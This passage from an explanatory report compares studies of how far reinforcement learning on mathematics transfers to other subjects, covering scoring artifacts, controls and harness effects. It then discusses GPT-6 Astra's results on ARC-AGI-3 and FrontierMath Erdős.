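| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | 3,000 in each of six subjects | Gains in mathematics, code and science, little in logic, simulation and tables |

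### Mathematics training with an SFT control

Huan and colleagues rewarded the RL copy for correct final answers. They trained the SFT copy to imitate chains of thought in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had reached the right answer. The table gives percentages for ten of the twelve tests.

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
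| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

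RL raised every score, while SFT lowered six of the eight outside mathematics. But some of these scores are too low to measure knowledge. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing would be right about half the time, yet the SFT copy scored 2.3%. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of its output. The same problem seems to have affected the starting model's score on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, which was 10.7%.

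The team's analysis of the models' word choices fits this explanation. When a prompt asked for a resignation email, the SFT copy filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a chain of thought. A user would still call that a fault, but it is different from forgetting medicine or programming, and a better prompt might partly fix it.

The team also measured how far training had moved the models' next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval it was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for another SFT copy, which had been trained to imitate answers that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking off. RL trains a model on its own answers, so one would expect smaller shifts. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, but SFT at a lower rate might have done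 less harm.

Huan and colleagues summarise the results in a transferability index:

index = average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score, so tests with very low starting scores dominate the average. ACPBench supplies about 87% of the RL copy's relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Calculated from the published scores, the index for those four tests is about 84% (the paper prints 79.6%), and without ACPBench it is 15%. The SFT copy trained on answers without thinking has the highest index in the study, 741.5%, because its mathematics improved so little that the formula divides by a small number. Plain differences in score are more informative. On the three reasoning tests that remain without ACPBench, RL added 15.1 points in science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6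 in medicine.

The team also compared models that other groups had published. All nine SFT models got worse on tests that need little reasoning, compared with one of the six RL models. However, all six RL models started from models that had only been pretrained, while seven of the SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions. Those seven had more existing ability to lose, which could explain much of the difference even if the two training methods were equally harmful.

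### Eighteen published models and three controlled runs

Hu and colleagues first tested 18 published RL models and their starting models on 16 benchmarks. On average, the RL models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in other subjects. The medians were a gain of 1.7 and a loss of 2.5, so a few extreme models do not explain the pattern.

RL may not explain all of the gains either. The study lists Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, yet it scored 56.2% on AIME 2024, while its supposed starting model scored 2.9%. Its developers probably did much other training in between. Answer formats also distort the scores here. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model built for programming, scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, while its RL version scored 76.8%.

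The controlled runs avoid the first problem. The team trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions from other subjects. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 points on other tests, and both changes were statistically significant.

Although its average score fell by 1.8 points, the mathematics copy improved on eight of the twelve tests outside mathematics, including six of the seven programming tests. The only drop of more than 3 points was on the financial test FinBench, from 52.0% to 44.7%. The average weights each test by its number of problems. With equal weights, it would show a gain of about 0.5 points.

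FinBench scores also fell by 4.8 points after training on code and by 10.6 after training on knowledge questions. Distance from the training subject can't fully explain these drops, because the copy trained on knowledge questions lost most on a test from its own broad subject. Something common to all three runs, such as a change in how the model presents its answers, would fit better, but the published scores can't confirm it.

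Two other results call for caution about effects of this size. The paper appears to report a second mathematics run of the same length, which produced a model that scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for the first. In a run that started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on mathematics raised scores in other subjects by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. The paper counts this run as further evidence of weak transfer because mathematics scores rose more (6.5 points), even though the other subjects also improved.

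### Six subjects and a guess about pretraining

Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 on each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained another copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on almost any subject. Scores in logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables rose meaningfully only when the training included the subject being tested. The copy trained on all six did about as well on each subject as the copy trained only on that subject.

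The team suggests that Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so RL on anything could bring out this knowledge. They did not measure what the model had seen. The controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in the last section, gives the idea some support, because skills transferred to a new setting only when pretraining had included enough of that setting.

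Difficulty could also explain why some subjects gained little from training on others. Within mathematics, training on other subjects raised scores on the easier tests much more than on AIME 2024, and programming tests showed the same pattern. The subjects that gained little also included some of the tests with the lowest starting scores, so a test might gain little because it is hard, because it is unfamiliar, or both. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing easy logic puzzles with mathematics problems that the starting model solves equally often.

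The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly on harder mathematics problems, the model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than after training on an unfiltered mixture, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems.

The study's largest contrast is on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six subjects scored 39.4%, while two models that other groups had trained on mathematics, from the same starting model, scored 1.0% and 0.6%. The multi-subject model had practised on puzzles of this kind, so its score shows learning within a subject. The mathematics models probably failed to write their answers in the required form, because the scoring gives partial credit and even a random arrangement should earn more than 1%.

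### Why the three studies disagree

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to differences in the structure of reasoning. They argue that mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, while law, finance and medicine require interpretation and background knowledge. To check this, they had a language model label the steps in another model's reasoning (planning, calculating, verifying and so on) and compared the proportions between subjects. On their scale, where 0 means identical, mathematics was 0.18 from code and 0.29 from the knowledge tests, while code was 0.69 from the knowledge tests. If their explanation is right, training on mathematics should help more with knowledge questions than training on code does. Yet the copy trained on code beat the copy trained on mathematics on three of the five knowledge tests. It also lost 4.7 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, although the similarity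 between code and mathematics should have helped it there.

Familiarity from pretraining explains the difference between subjects in Cheng's study better than it explains the disagreement between studies. Law and medicine are common topics on the web, but performance in neither improved reliably in Hu's runs.

The two papers word their conclusions differently partly because they use different controls. When Huan and colleagues write that RL generalises well, much of their evidence is that RL did less harm than SFT. Hu and colleagues ask only whether scores rose above the starting model's. RL can do less harm than SFT without improving on the starting model, as would have happened in the law example if the model's score had stayed at 60%.

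Differences in the starting model probably explain most of what remains. Two of the studies began with models that had only been pretrained and still had to learn to answer questions in the expected form. Training on any subject teaches this, which raises scores on every test that requires it. Hu's main starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so it had less to gain in this way. Cheng and colleagues tried to guard against the problem by training each copy until its scores levelled off. That makes the trained copies comparable with one another, but poor formatting still lowers the starting model's score.

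As a second control, researchers could train another copy of the model with a reward for the answer's format alone, as Shao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They could then count as transfer only the gains from RL on correct answers that exceed this copy's gains.

The evidence is also narrow. Most of the controlled runs used Qwen models, as did *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which applied the same design to mathematics, code and puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the three studies trained models without tools. The skill of writing and running code, learned on mathematics problems, might transfer to tables or finance more easily than a way of reasoning in words does.

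### New games under two sets of conditions

Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, can only choose problems whose answers it is unlikely to have seen. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading model when the benchmark was released in March 2026 was 0.50%.

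ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on a set of unpublished games, depending on the harness. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

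| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the difference of 36 to 81 points comes from the harness. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games but, with the Standard harness, often lost track of what it had worked out. Because the Provider Adapter adds two features, the scores don't show how much each contributes.

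The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, which suits comparisons between models. The Provider Adapter shows what a customer could get by using OpenAI's own features. Neither column gives the model's "true" ability, and different models' scores should not be compared across columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large improvement for Sol from the same two features.

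With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The median for each level covers only the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. A search through every possible move would have used more moves than Astra did.

Astra is unlikely to have recalled solutions to unpublished games, but developers had been able to play the public games since March and could have built thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize notes that the games have a fixed format, predictable rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

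### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics has no published answer to recall. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The accompanying paper, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, describes how Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were open in August 2026. He chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal.

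A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This difference alone is weak evidence that Astra is better, since McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5. When Epoch AI ran further attempts, Astra solved the first problem in all six and the second in all four, so neither success was a fluke.

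Those further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, cost more than $220,000 and brought the number of problems solved to five. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617. All three exceeded the $300 limit, so the 3% figure describes Astra's performance under that limit. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed.

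A model may fail even when it can do the mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. They do not count towards any model's score. A list of solved problems gives no success rate unless the developer also says how many it tried and at what cost. Epoch AI complained in September that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained such results.

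The published solutions will also enter later training data. Of the models that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October, the newest had a stated training cutoff of June 2026, before any of the solutions were published. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare every model on the rest. If it had to leave out all 17 solved problems, 51 would remain.

### What results on closed models leave open

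Although Astra had no published proofs to recall, it could have practised on thousands of similar conjectures written in Lean, or read a paper containing most of the argument. OpenAI does not publish its training problems, so nobody outside the company can say how similar they are to the 68 conjectures. If they are similar, the two solutions show narrow generalisation to very hard problems, but if the training contained nothing like the conjectures, they show much broader generalisation.

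These results also can't show that RL produced the ability. Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and use of tools, and any of these differences could have contributed to the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Turning the reasoning off does not recreate the model as it was before RL, which was also true of GPT-5.4 in the typing-error experiment.

A developer could answer the question about RL without releasing any model. It would save a checkpoint just before RL begins, run that checkpoint and the finished model on the same problems with the same harness and budget, and publish both scores. To keep formatting errors from lowering the checkpoint's score, it could put worked examples in the prompt or briefly fine-tune the checkpoint on the answer format. The developer would also need to describe the problems and games used in training for readers to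 know how far the gain generalised.
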